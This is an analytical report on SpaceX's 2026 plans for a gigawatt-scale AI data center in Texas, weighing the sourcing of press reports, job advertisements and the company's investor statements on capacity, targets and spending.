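# SpaceX's July 2026 search for land for a giant ground data center

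## SpaceX, xAI and the data centers they already ran in July 2026

SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service, and since early 2026 it has also developed artificial intelligence. On 22 July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that the company was preparing at least one new data center in Texas, at least as large as its existing hub around Memphis, Tennessee. Mehraj (2026) summarized the story for Reuters in *SpaceX plans Texas data center expansion, The Information reports*. Although SpaceX was also promoting a plan at the time to do AI computing on satellites, by November it had announced two ground campuses, one at Starbase, its headquarters on the Texas coast, and one in Cochise County, Arizona, together costing more than $74 billion.

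### How xAI became part of SpaceX

xAI began in 2023 as a separate Musk company. Its main product is Grok, a family of AI models that answer questions and write text and code, and in March 2025 it absorbed X, the social network once known as Twitter. SpaceX then acquired xAI, with X inside it, on 2 February 2026. In Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), people familiar with the deal put SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion.

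Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so SpaceX restated its past accounts as though they had always been one company. *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing, lists $12.7 billion of AI capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power plants) for 2025. xAI spent that money before the merger. In the first quarter of 2026, AI accounted for $7.7 billion of about $10.1 billion in total capital expenditure, and the rest went to rockets and Starlink.

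SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, raising $75 billion and ending the day with a market value of around $2.2 trillion. It was the largest stock market debut in history, according to Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026). Musk was to keep about 82% of the votes. The listing matters to anyone following the data centers mostly because a public company has to publish results every quarter and answer for what it tells investors. xAI, as a private company, had no such duty.

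Pulse 2.0 (2026) reported that xAI's account on X posted "We are now @SpaceXAI" on 6 July, about two weeks before The Information's story. SpaceXAI is the same AI business under a new name. Press reports and public records from 2026 name the owner of the same buildings as xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX.

### What fills an AI data center

An AI data center is one or more large buildings full of GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of them. Servers hold the GPUs, racks hold the servers, and a fast network connects the racks so that thousands of chips can work on a single problem. Nearly all the electricity the data center uses becomes heat. Much of the remaining equipment either delivers power, like transformers and batteries, or removes heat, like pumps and chillers. The industry calls the resulting computing capacity "compute".

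SpaceX cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that most AI companies spend about 70% of a data center's capital cost on processors and other computing equipment and about 30% on construction, which includes the power and cooling systems and the grid connection.

AI companies use GPUs for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model. It can occupy a whole cluster for a long time, and because the chips constantly exchange results, it favors putting as many as possible close together on one network. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model each time somebody uses it. Each request is separate, so a company can spread the work over many smaller sites. In its prospectus, SpaceX proposes smaller, modular data centers for inference on the ground, and it gives inference as its example of work for satellites. But the same GPUs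 can do either job, so the size of a planned campus is at best weak evidence of what the campus is for.

### Why the unit is the gigawatt

A watt measures how fast something uses energy. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). A site that draws 1 GW uses as much electricity as around a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and public documents. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The larger of SpaceX's two Memphis-area complexes had about 946 MW of power capacity by November, Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

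Electricity is a better measure of a data center's size than chip count or floor area, because a new GPU does far more work than one from a few years ago and newer racks pack more chips into the same space. It is also often the scarcest input, and outsiders can estimate it from physical evidence. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 chillers at one Memphis site in August 2025, inferred about 200 MW of cooling, and from that estimated that the site could run roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That comes to about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, 1 GW would run about 550,000 GB200s.

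A data center's capacity in gigawatts can refer to the power drawn by the whole facility or by its computing equipment alone. Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times as much as the computing equipment, with cooling accounting for much of the difference. A company with 1 GW of computing equipment may therefore need a 1.3 GW power supply.

SpaceX's headline figure is "nameplate compute", a term the company has not defined, as Bavto (2026) pointed out in an analysis for the data center directory Baxtel. The term most naturally means the rated power of the computing equipment that SpaceX has installed. Power-and-cooling capacity, by contrast, is the electricity and cooling available for equipment, whether or not the chips have arrived. Musk told investors in August that he wants far more of this capacity than his GPUs can use. This is sensible given the prices,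 because leaving an expensive chip without electricity wastes more money than leaving a chiller unused.

According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, the site with the 119 chillers held GPU servers rated at about 830 MW in mid-June 2026, with enough cooling for about 850 MW of computing equipment and enough electricity for about 900 MW. If the servers' rating is the nameplate figure, SpaceX could have added about 20 MW of chips before it ran short of cooling, and with more chillers about another 50 MW before it ran short of power. This gap between chips and power was small, but it will be much larger at new sites if Musk follows the plan he described. A campus announced at several gigawatts of power could then hold far fewer gigawatts of working chips for some time.

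### The Colossus sites

Colossus is SpaceXAI's name for its data centers around Memphis. The first, Colossus 1, is on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis. Colossus 2 has buildings on Tulane Road, also in Memphis, and on Stateline Road in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state border.

Colossus 1 used to be an Electrolux appliance factory, with 785,000 square feet of floor on 217 acres. xAI moved in as a tenant in June 2024, and a SpaceX affiliate has since bought the property for $185 million, according to CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026). At the start of September 2024, Musk posted that 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs were running there and that the job had taken 122 days (Fortune, 2024). He planned to double the number within months. A year later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the site at about 300 MW, with roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips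 and 30,000 of the newer GB200s. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took all of Colossus 1 for its own use. The two companies then described it as having more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs (Quartz, 2026).

SpaceX compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center. The comparison is somewhat flattering, since the benchmark is for building on empty land and xAI started with a factory shell. SpaceX says every data center it had in June 2026 was converted from an existing industrial site. Its speed in Memphis is therefore a decent guide to how fast it could fill a Texas warehouse, but a poorer guide to how fast it could build from scratch. The Information's report included both options.

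Colossus 2 followed the same method on a larger scale. In March 2025, xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet and two adjacent sites totaling 100 acres. SpaceX says the first cluster there took 91 days to bring online. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects, estimates that Colossus 2 has roughly 550,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 GPUs, which would bring the total with Colossus 1 to about 770,000.

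Reports in July gave the combined size as about 1 GW, the figure in SpaceX's June prospectus, but this was probably out of date by then. On 4 August SpaceX reported 1.4 GW at the end of June, up from 400 MW a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Bavto lists 1.0 GW for the first quarter, and the increase from that figure matches the extra 400 MW that SpaceX had described in the prospectus as the next phase of Colossus 2. Adding the 300 MW at Colossus 1 to Epoch AI's mid-June estimate for Colossus 2 gives a little over 1.1 GW. So a Texas site "as large as Memphis" might have meant 1 GW or 1.4 GW, depending on how recent a number The Information's sources had in mind.

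Colossus 1 buys power from the public grid when it can. When the utility cuts back its supply, the site uses its own gas turbines and Megapacks, which are large Tesla batteries. Colossus 2 had no utility power when Cleanview examined it. In May 2025 the Memphis utility was studying options for supplying it with 260 MW to 1.1 GW, but xAI had not submitted a final request. Gas turbines at a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven supplied all its electricity and had about 1.3 GW of capacity in mid-May 2026. With the usual overhead for cooling, 830 MW of servers would need nearly 1.1 GW of that.

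xAI put the turbines in Mississippi and most of the early computing in Tennessee. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues link this choice to opposition in Memphis, and note that Mississippi regulators let xAI run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) calls faster approval only a possible reason. On-site generation (power made at the data center, here mostly with gas turbines) spared xAI the wait for a large grid connection. It also made the company dependent on air-quality regulators, and air permits are among the better public evidence of what it plans to build.

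### Starmind and the order of events

Starmind is SpaceX's planned constellation of up to one million solar-powered satellites carrying AI computers. *SpaceX seeks FCC nod to build data center constellation in space* (Pashankar and Grush, 2026) describes the filing in which the company proposed the idea to the Federal Communications Commission, the US satellite regulator. In its June prospectus, SpaceX said it expected to start launching AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest, so any computing it needed before then would have to come from the ground.

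The main dates, all in 2026:

- 30 January: SpaceX asks the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to one million data center satellites.
- 2 February: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- 6 May: Anthropic and SpaceX announce their deal for Colossus 1.
- 5 June: SpaceX announces a deal to supply Google with computing from October (Bavto).
- 12 June: SpaceX shares begin trading.
- 6 July: xAI becomes SpaceXAI.
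- 22 July: The Information reports the search for sites in Texas.
- 4 August: SpaceX publishes its first quarterly results as a listed company.
- By November: SpaceX has announced the Starbase and Cochise County campuses.
- 9 December: hearings on both campuses are due.

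## What the July 2026 reports said and what they rested on

The Information's 22 July story was for subscribers, so most people read about it second-hand. Reuters summarized it the same day, and within two days trade sites and outlets in China, Taiwan and France had published their own versions. *马斯克继续加码！SpaceX AI在德克萨斯州布局大数据中心，规模或超孟菲斯设施*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, is a detailed one. IT之家 (IT Home) published a shorter Chinese version, *马斯克SpaceXAI正计划在得州建设大型AI数据中心，对标孟菲斯算力集群* (2026), the next morning. The brokerage Webull posted what looks like a machine translation of another account, which is weaker evidence than the rest but has a few details they lack.

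### The claims and the people behind them

Between them, these versions give a fair picture of how The Information sourced its main claims.

| Claim in the 22 July story | Source, according to the retellings |
|---|---|
| At least one large new data center in Texas | People familiar with the matter, according to Mehraj, who gives no number |
| Several possible sites examined in recent months | Two people, according to Webull |
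| Several new buildings, or a converted warehouse | Two people, according to 卜 |
| A scale similar to the Memphis-area hub, or larger | People familiar with the plans, according to IT之家, again without a number |
| Some data center staff already in Texas | No separate source in Mehraj or 卜 |
| No timetable yet | No separate source in 卜 |

The two people behind the site visits and the two behind the building options are probably the same pair.

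The claims about site visits and staff transfers are firmer than those about the data center's scale and building type. Someone who took part in the visits or transfers would know whether they happened, and a later change of plan would not make those claims untrue. The scale and building type were still only intentions in July, so SpaceX could drop them without anyone having misled a reporter. Even the firmer claims don't show that SpaceX would buy land, since a company can visit many sites without buying any.

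Unnamed sources also raise the usual problems. A person "familiar with the matter" could be an employee, a contractor, a broker or a landowner, and a landowner who hopes to sell has a reason to exaggerate the buyer's interest. Two people who sat in the same meeting are closer to one source than to two. The management of the data centers had also changed that spring, so a source who left or changed jobs around then could know of plans that the new managers had since dropped. Ross Nordeen, the xAI co-founder who had overseen the data centers' construction, left in March, according to 卜. In early April SpaceXAI's president, Michael Nicolls, put Jake Palmer in charge of physical infrastructure and Daniel Dueri in charge of computing infrastructure.

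The Information had been right about the same business seven months earlier, which counts in its favor. On 30 December 2025 it reported that xAI had bought a third building in the Memphis area, next to Colossus 2 in Southaven. Musk confirmed the purchase on X the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025). The Information based that story on property records and a person familiar with the plans. Neither Mehraj nor 卜 mentions a deed, a lease or a permit for Texas, so the July story seems to have rested only on human sources and job advertisements.

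SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the story. A day later it had still not confirmed the project, according to eWeek's *SpaceX Plans New Texas AI Data Center, Report Says* (2026). This silence is weak evidence either way. Companies ignore many false stories, but a company negotiating for land also has good reason to keep quiet about a true one, because sellers ask for more when they know who is buying.

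### The job advertisements

Anyone could check the job advertisements. One report credits The Information with noticing that SpaceXAI had recently posted infrastructure jobs in Austin, Bastrop and Conroe, and eWeek cites the trade publication Data Center Dynamics for the same three towns. The Information and Data Center Dynamics could have read the same public job board, so their reports may not be independent confirmations.

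The most relevant advertisement is for xAI's *Data Center Development Lead*, a job in Bastrop, about 30 miles southeast of Austin. Two of the six duties concern real estate. The person hired would help the facilities team find "prospective properties of interest", negotiate leases and purchases, and end or sublet unwanted leases, and would work with the legal and finance departments to close these deals. The other four duties cover the design and installation of data center equipment, dealings with researchers and vendors, and forecasts of how much capacity xAI would need.

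xAI wanted someone in central Texas who could find and acquire property, in a job that was otherwise about data centers, which fits The Information's account well. The job posting is much weaker evidence of where the property would be. xAI preferred candidates with a real estate license in California, Washington, Texas or Florida. That list leaves out Tennessee and Mississippi, home to the Colossus sites, which suggests that the company was looking beyond Memphis, but it includes three states besides Texas. The job was also fairly junior, requiring a bachelor's degree and two years of experience, or five years without a degree. Whoever took it was more likely to do legwork for a search than to choose the site of a project costing tens of billions of dollars.

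Bastrop also has an innocent explanation. On 8 June SpaceX announced that it would build a satellite factory there with 11 million square feet of floor space, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory*. The company was already hiring in the town for related work, under some job titles that could easily mislead. SpaceX's *Sr. Civil Engineer, Land Development (Starlink)* (2026) was posted on 1 June, and its *Sr. Supplier Development Engineer, Data Center (Starlink)* (2026) on 21 July, the day before The Information's story. Both jobs are in the Starlink satellite program. SpaceX's *Bastrop Site Expansion Manager* is for a planner to oversee the growth of the production campus. Someone searching for SpaceX jobs in Bastrop with "land", "data center" or "expansion" in the title would have found these three whether or not the company wanted a giant data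 center in Texas.

The satellite factory does not fully explain the development lead job, because xAI placed the advertisement itself and focused it on AI data centers. The factory may well explain why the job was based in Bastrop, since SpaceX had a growing campus there and someone who spends the week visiting properties around the state still needs an office.

The advertisements for Conroe, about 40 miles north of Houston, are more explicit. xAI's *Logistics Specialist (Temporary)* offered six-month contracts to support its "data center construction, expansion, and operations in Jacksonville, Florida and Conroe, Texas". Workers would receive, track and move servers, network gear, and power and cooling equipment. A companion post, *Warehouse Supervisor (Temporary)*, was for someone to run the warehouse in either town.

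These posts were more than a month old when The Information's story appeared. A copy of the logistics advertisement on the job site Jobera, xAI's *Logistics Specialist (Temporary)* (2026), is dated 10 June. On 16 June Hugo (2026), writing for a recruitment site, described the jobs in Conroe and Jacksonville and listed two more, for a procurement analyst and a warehouse manager. The company later changed the name in the logistics post from xAI to SpaceXAI, so anyone who saw that version in July could have mistaken it for a new job.

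A planned chip factory is one possible reason for the interest in Conroe. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026) reports that SpaceX and Tesla plan to spend at least $55 billion to build it, and that a public notice named Grimes County, which borders Conroe's county, as a possible location. The factory would explain why Musk's companies had people in the area, but it does not explain the advertisements well, since they are about servers and data center construction and do not mention chip making.

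A staging warehouse fits the text better, because the supervisor's duties were to receive equipment, store it, and send it to construction crews and data centers when they needed it. A building in Conroe could serve one or more sites anywhere in Texas. It could even serve Memphis, although that is more than 450 miles away and SpaceXAI has plenty of warehouse space there.

The evidence in Jacksonville was nearly the same as in Conroe. SpaceXAI had sent staff to Jacksonville and advertised data center jobs there, according to 卜. A likely reason, 卜 adds, is that Musk had bought APR Energy in May. APR is a Jacksonville-based supplier of power-generation equipment that had previously sold turbines to SpaceXAI. It also did business in Texas, so the Conroe posts may have been related to turbines too. Neither of the two campuses that SpaceX has since announced is in Florida. If staff transfers and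 a few warehouse jobs did not lead to a giant data center in Jacksonville, they were not strong evidence of one in Conroe.

Later events support this caution. SpaceX went on to announce a Texas campus at Starbase, nearly 300 miles south of Bastrop (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk wants to build a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer*). The job advertisements had the right state but, judging from that announcement, the wrong town. A later SpaceXAI job list still included the temporary post for Conroe and Jacksonville, alongside data center jobs mostly around Memphis, so the company may still have a use for Conroe that it has not explained.

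### The Supermicro statement

Charles Liang runs Supermicro, which supplies SpaceXAI with Nvidia-based servers and the equipment to cool them. In June, 卜 reports, he wrote on X that his company was helping SpaceXAI build another gigawatt-scale AI data center within a year, but he did not say where.

Unlike The Information's sources, Liang spoke under his own name, and the head of a major supplier should know about an order of that size. But he also had a commercial reason to talk about it. A gigawatt is more impressive to announce than a batch of servers, and Supermicro had publicized its work for SpaceXAI several times before.

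Liang's statement and the Texas story both concern a new data center about as large as the existing ones, but the statement fits the third building in Southaven at least as well. When Musk announced that purchase in December, he wrote that the building would bring xAI's computing capacity to almost 2 GW, according to Bloomberg. SpaceX had about 1 GW in the first quarter of 2026, so the building would add roughly one more. It is a warehouse of about 75,000 square meters (some 800,000 square feet), and SpaceXAI was reportedly still pressing ahead with a third Memphis-area data center in July. The main difficulty is that "new" is an odd way to describe a converted warehouse, though Liang could have meant what was going inside it. SpaceX might also have had Arizona in mind by then. The statement is therefore decent evidence that SpaceXAI had another gigawatt on the way, but almost no evidence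 about Texas.

### How the story changed as it spread

Mehraj worded the claims loosely. In the Reuters summary, SpaceX was "preparing for" a data center, had "explored" sites, was "considering" ways to build, and aimed for a scale similar to Memphis or larger. Other outlets made several of these points more definite, starting with the size. Reuters had given about 1 GW as the capacity of the existing Memphis hub, but Benzinga (2026) wrote that the new center was expected to "match or exceed 1 gigawatt". The summary above the article by 卜 describes a plan for at least one gigawatt-scale center, although the text below it refers only to a large one. Inferring 1 GW from the Reuters figures is reasonable arithmetic, but it turns a comparison with Memphis into a specification, and Memphis had probably already exceeded 1 GW.

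The project also seemed to move closer to construction. *SpaceXAI reportedly eyes Texas expansion in broader AI infrastructure push* (Chen, 2026) includes "reportedly" in its title but opens by stating without qualification that SpaceXAI "is laying the groundwork". eWeek inferred from the staff transfers that planning had gone "beyond the early stages". That might have been true, but companies in the early stages also send a few people to look at sites.

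The possibility that SpaceX might lease an existing building, such as a warehouse, also faded from the coverage. IT之家 mentioned only construction from scratch. On 24 July the French technology site Clubic published *Jamais rassasiée… SpaceX cherche maintenant à s'accaparer de nouvelles terres* (Rochefort, 2026), with a headline about an insatiable company out to grab new land for a gigantic data center.

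The industry directory Baxtel went furthest, giving its *xAI* entry for Texas the status "land secured", with an opening planned for 2027 and expansions through 2028. But the same entry describes SpaceXAI as still exploring locations and deciding between new buildings and warehouses, which is hard to reconcile with having secured land. The status may just be the standard label for one of Baxtel's categories. Baxtel gives no source for the dates, and in July there was no timetable. The entry also places the planned chip factory in Conroe instead of Grimes County, which makes Conroe look like more of a hub than the public notice supports.

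eWeek and Benzinga both credit The Information for the Texas plan, so their reports add no evidence beyond the two or more people who spoke to The Information. Someone who searched for the story in August would have found a capacity of a gigawatt, a start date and a plot of land, and could easily have concluded that several newsrooms had confirmed these details.

### The purpose the story suggested, and what it left open

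The retellings mostly present the Texas plan as part of SpaceX's growing business of renting out computing power. Mehraj ended the Reuters summary with SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google, and Chen wrote that the expansion could strengthen SpaceX's ambitions as a major provider of AI infrastructure. The version on Webull adds that Grok sales had fallen short of expectations, and that the Texas expansion could make SpaceXAI an important cloud computing company if it succeeded.

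This motive is plausible, but it seems to be the reporters' interpretation. None of these versions attributes it to anyone who heard SpaceX's managers explain why they wanted the site. Weak sales of Grok would leave the company with less use for its own chips and more reason to rent them out. But 卜 mentions two facts that suggest SpaceX might need the computing power itself. Musk had said that SpaceX could take back the rented computing power if it needed to. SpaceX had also agreed to buy Cursor, a startup that makes AI coding tools, for $60 billion, and Cursor was planning to develop a leading general-purpose model by the end of the year, which would take a lot of chips to train.

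Local opposition in Memphis is another possible motive. Residents, politicians and environmental groups there had objected to SpaceXAI's gas turbines and water use, and the company had made matters worse by postponing an $80 million wastewater recycling plant while it cut costs, according to 卜. A site in another state would spread that risk, but nobody in the retellings says this is why SpaceX was looking.

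How SpaceX would pay was also unclear. 卜 reports that SpaceX's AI capital expenditure in the first quarter was already about three times that of a year earlier, and that Morgan Stanley had forecast the AI business would burn $120 billion of cash over 2026 and 2027, mostly because of infrastructure. Neither Mehraj nor 卜 gives a price for the Texas plan, a figure in gigawatts or a source of electricity, and neither describes how a ground site would fit with Starmind. IT之家 mentioned SpaceX's satellite plans as background to the Texas story, but cited no source on how the company meant to divide its computing between satellites and the ground.

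The plans were also still changing. A later story in The Information, *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*, reported that Musk had put a new team of rocket engineers in charge of the data centers, and that they were taking a "very different" approach from the one used to build so quickly in Memphis. By November, the outlet's *The Blue Wave May Not Stop Musk's Texas Data Center Ambitions* described his plans for Texas as ambitious but behind those of OpenAI and others in the state.

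## What SpaceX told investors about building on the ground

SpaceX gave investors many capacity and price figures in the prospectus for its June listing and on earnings calls on 4 August and 20 October. The people who talked to The Information in July gave neither a capacity in gigawatts nor a price for the new data center. SpaceX's statements to investors strongly suggest that it needed a new data center, but give little indication of where it would be.

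### Ground first, orbit later

SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, on 20 May. According to Sutherland's *From Starlink to SkyMind*, SpaceX planned to build AI computing capacity, expand Starlink and launch rockets more often in the near term, and to pursue its off-Earth projects in the long term. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* describes the orbital data centers as a long-term bet on getting around the limits of power grids.

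Neither the next phase of Colossus 2 nor the modular inference data centers in the June version of the prospectus would need a new site as big as Memphis. SpaceX either already had a larger plan it had not yet described, or expanded its plan over the summer.

SpaceX also warned that the orbital plan might fail. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes an April draft of the prospectus, in which SpaceX wrote that its work on orbital AI computing was at an early stage, involved unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". Musk had recently called AI data centers in space a "no-brainer". Particle News adds that the company's growth plan depended on frequently launching and reusing Starship, its largest rocket, and that SpaceX mentioned past delays and test failures.

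These warnings are weaker evidence of doubt than they seem. US law requires a prospectus to list risks, and Reuters notes that the list also helps protect the company from later lawsuits, so its lawyers have reason to be thorough. The June version's earliest launch date for the first AI satellites, 2028, is more informative.

By August Musk was more optimistic. He told investors on a 4 August call that Starmind launches would start "next year", in 2027 (SpaceX, 2026). He also said SpaceX would use the satellites' computer on the ground. It is a simplified version of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that holds 72 GPUs, and Musk expected it to be cheaper and more effective than the standard rack. If SpaceX is designing one computer for both orbit and the ground, a large ground campus is only weak evidence that it has given up on Starmind.

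The law may explain some of this change in tone. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the third quarter, lists several forward-looking statements, including ones about its ability to expand its computing, finish data centers and obtain enough power and GPUs. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a public company that labels its forecasts this way and adds proper warnings is hard to sue merely because it missed a target. The protection does not cover initial public offerings, so SpaceX had more reason to be careful in June than in August. It also does not cover figures for the past. If SpaceX misstated what it had already spent or installed, investors and the SEC could sue, which is a good reason to trust its reported figures much more than its targets.

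### The capacity SpaceX has reported

SpaceX's nameplate compute grew from 400 MW in mid-2025 to 1.0 GW at the end of March 2026, 1.4 GW at the end of June and 1.7 GW at the end of September.

SpaceX did not define nameplate compute on the August call, but *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis in an investment newsletter, reports that the company's second-quarter filing does. SpaceX multiplies the number of GPUs installed at the end of the quarter by the full power draw of each, leaving out cooling, power losses and the rest of the building's load. The measure is outside the audited accounts and other companies may count differently, so it is best for comparing SpaceX's own figures over time.

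In August, SpaceX expected to end the year with more than 2 GW. On 20 October it raised the forecast to between 2.5 and 3 GW, although it had added only 0.3 GW in the third quarter, down from 0.4 GW in the second. Even reaching 2.5 GW would require adding 0.8 GW in three months, about twice what it added in the second quarter.

SpaceX said in October that it was bringing roughly 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips online each month. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that this pace adds about 0.3 to 0.4 GW a month, which would be enough. SpaceX broadcast the call on X, and the published transcripts differ on some numbers. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, expected 2.2 GW by the end of October according to two transcripts, and nearly 2 GW according to a third. The lower number fits the pace of chip installation better.

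### The targets for the end of 2027

Musk has given targets for both compute and power-and-cooling capacity, and between the two calls he also changed how he counted them.

| Measure | 4 August | 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute at the end of 2027 | Closer to 10 GW than to 5 | 13 GW or more |
| Compute added during 2027 | About 6 to 8 GW, by an outside reading | About 10 GW |
| Power-and-cooling capacity | 20 GW in total, or about 15 GW after delays | 20 GW added during 2027, which Musk called difficult |

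*SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis three days after the August call, gives an outside estimate of SpaceX's growth. The estimate is close to the difference between "closer to 10 than 5", which means at least 7.5 GW, and the little over 2 GW that SpaceX expected to have at the start of 2027. The October total is 12.5 to 13 GW, which adds 10 GW to the 2.5 to 3 GW that SpaceX then expected to have at the end of 2026. *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) specifies that the 10 GW would be on land, so SpaceX was not counting on satellites to reach it.

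In October Musk was "highly confident" of adding 10 GW and said he would be surprised by a total below 13 GW, according to Cape Fear Advisors. He also saw a small chance of exceeding 20 GW of compute. In August he had not expected to reach 20 GW even for power and cooling. He called that figure a "tentative target" and estimated 15 GW, assuming about a quarter of the projects would run late.

Nameplate compute leaves out cooling and other overhead. Using Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.3 to include them, 10 GW of compute needs 13 GW of power, so the August plan had only about 2 GW to spare after delays. The October target of 13 GW of compute would need about 17 GW of power, more than Musk had thought realistic in August. SpaceX could still meet that target if it added most of the 20 GW in its new plan to the power it already had.

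Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Musk in August how confident he was about permits, chips and turbines for this expansion. Musk replied that SpaceX would have far more power and cooling than it needed and that Nvidia would supply "a very significant percent of their GPUs next year", according to SpaceX's transcript. He did not mention permits or name a site. He described the 20 GW as the sum of "a series of projects". The Information had reported on at least one new data center two weeks earlier, and Musk was evidently planning several.

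Musk's dates often slip. On the same call he said that the next Starship flight was tentatively scheduled for the end of August, and that SpaceX would try to catch the ship with its launch tower if regulators agreed. Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*, links to a 28 September report of the flight. The flight was about a month late, although Musk had made the forecast less than a month ahead. On 20 October SpaceX was still planning the catch, for the following flight.

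Opening data centers is different from flying rockets, and SpaceXAI has done it unusually fast. So far the company has raised its computing forecast for 2026 rather than missed it. But to add 10 GW in 2027, SpaceX would have to bring on more than 0.8 GW every month, about eight times its third-quarter average and at least twice the rate it described in October.

SpaceX's long-range financial targets have also moved quickly. In August Musk said he expected $1 trillion of revenue in 2030, a year earlier than he had previously forecast. Eleven weeks later he spoke of an annualized rate of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. An annualized rate is easier to reach than a full year's revenue, but this was still a huge change for a company that had just reported $14.6 billion for the quarter. I would be wary of treating any of the 2027 numbers as a construction schedule.

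### What cannot fit at Memphis

By a generous estimate, the Memphis area might hold around 3.4 GW, more than twice what SpaceX had in June. Musk expected the area to have almost 2 GW with the third building. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also describe a newer building, nicknamed MiniHard, that will probably reach 450 to 500 MW. If Musk's figure doesn't include that building, the total is about 2.5 GW. The Memphis utility had also studied supplying Colossus 2 with up to 1.1 GW from the grid, which could run roughly another 0.85 GW of computing equipment.

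Subtracting this from the October target of 13 GW leaves 9.6 GW to build elsewhere. Even the lowest reading of the August target, 7.5 GW, leaves about 4 GW, nearly three times SpaceX's entire capacity at the end of June. The company could miss the October target by more than 70% and still need space outside Memphis.

SpaceX therefore needed new sites for its 2027 plans, regardless of what The Information's sources knew. It could buy more property around Memphis, but that would also be new land, and SpaceX would need another large source of power in a place where residents were already fighting the turbines. For 2026, SpaceX could probably reach its original goal of 2 GW at the sites it had, so the case for new land depends on Musk being serious about at least a fair part of what he said about 2027.

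The subtraction does not show that the site would be in Texas. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected SpaceX to search nationwide for land with easy permitting and access to natural gas, since it would have to generate most of its power on site. They thought there were more than enough options, and that SpaceX could build new shells or convert existing buildings, as it had done at Colossus 1 and 2. SemiAnalysis sells subscribers its list of suitable sites and available gas equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but also more data than most commentators.

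### Spending and cash

SpaceX's capital expenditure has grown faster than its computing capacity.

| Quarter of 2026 | Compute at the end of the quarter | Total capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 GW | About $10.1 billion |
| Second | 1.4 GW | $18.4 billion |
| Third | 1.7 GW | $19.6 billion |
| Fourth (October forecast) | 2.5 to 3 GW | $35 billion to $40 billion |

Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) calculates that AI accounted for $7.7 billion of the first-quarter total and $15.8 billion, or 86%, of the second-quarter total. Analysts had expected total spending of $13.2 billion in the second quarter. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Fortune that the shares fell after the results because AI spending was more than double what analysts expected. The shares had already lost about half their value since their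 June peak, and Fortune (2026) reported that investors worried Musk had oversold the company's prospects.

On the August call, Johnsen told analysts to expect similar spending in each of the next two quarters. His forecast held for the third quarter, but in October he roughly doubled the one for the fourth. The new figure covers the whole company, including rockets and Starlink, so it is evidence of a faster build-out but not of where SpaceX is building. It brings total spending for 2026 to between $83 billion and $88 billion. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) describes how analysts had already raised their forecasts sharply in August. Before the October results they still expected only about $70 billion, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

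SpaceX can afford this for now. It ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities, mostly from its stock market listing, which raised $85.7 billion after costs. It had also sold $25 billion of bonds at an average interest rate of 5.855% and used part of the money to repay a $20 billion loan. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) listed how fast SpaceX would spend its $100 billion as something to watch. By the end of September, the total had fallen by about $10 billion, to $51.3 billion in cash and $38.6 billion in securities.

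The decline was smaller than the quarter's capital expenditure partly because SpaceX made a $4.4 billion profit, its first as a public company. It also owed suppliers and others $5.0 billion more than three months earlier, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

### Paying for 10 GW

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that new capacity costs $50 billion per GW. At that price, adding 10 GW in 2027 would cost $500 billion, more than five times SpaceX's cash and securities at the end of September and nearly six times its likely capital expenditure for 2026.

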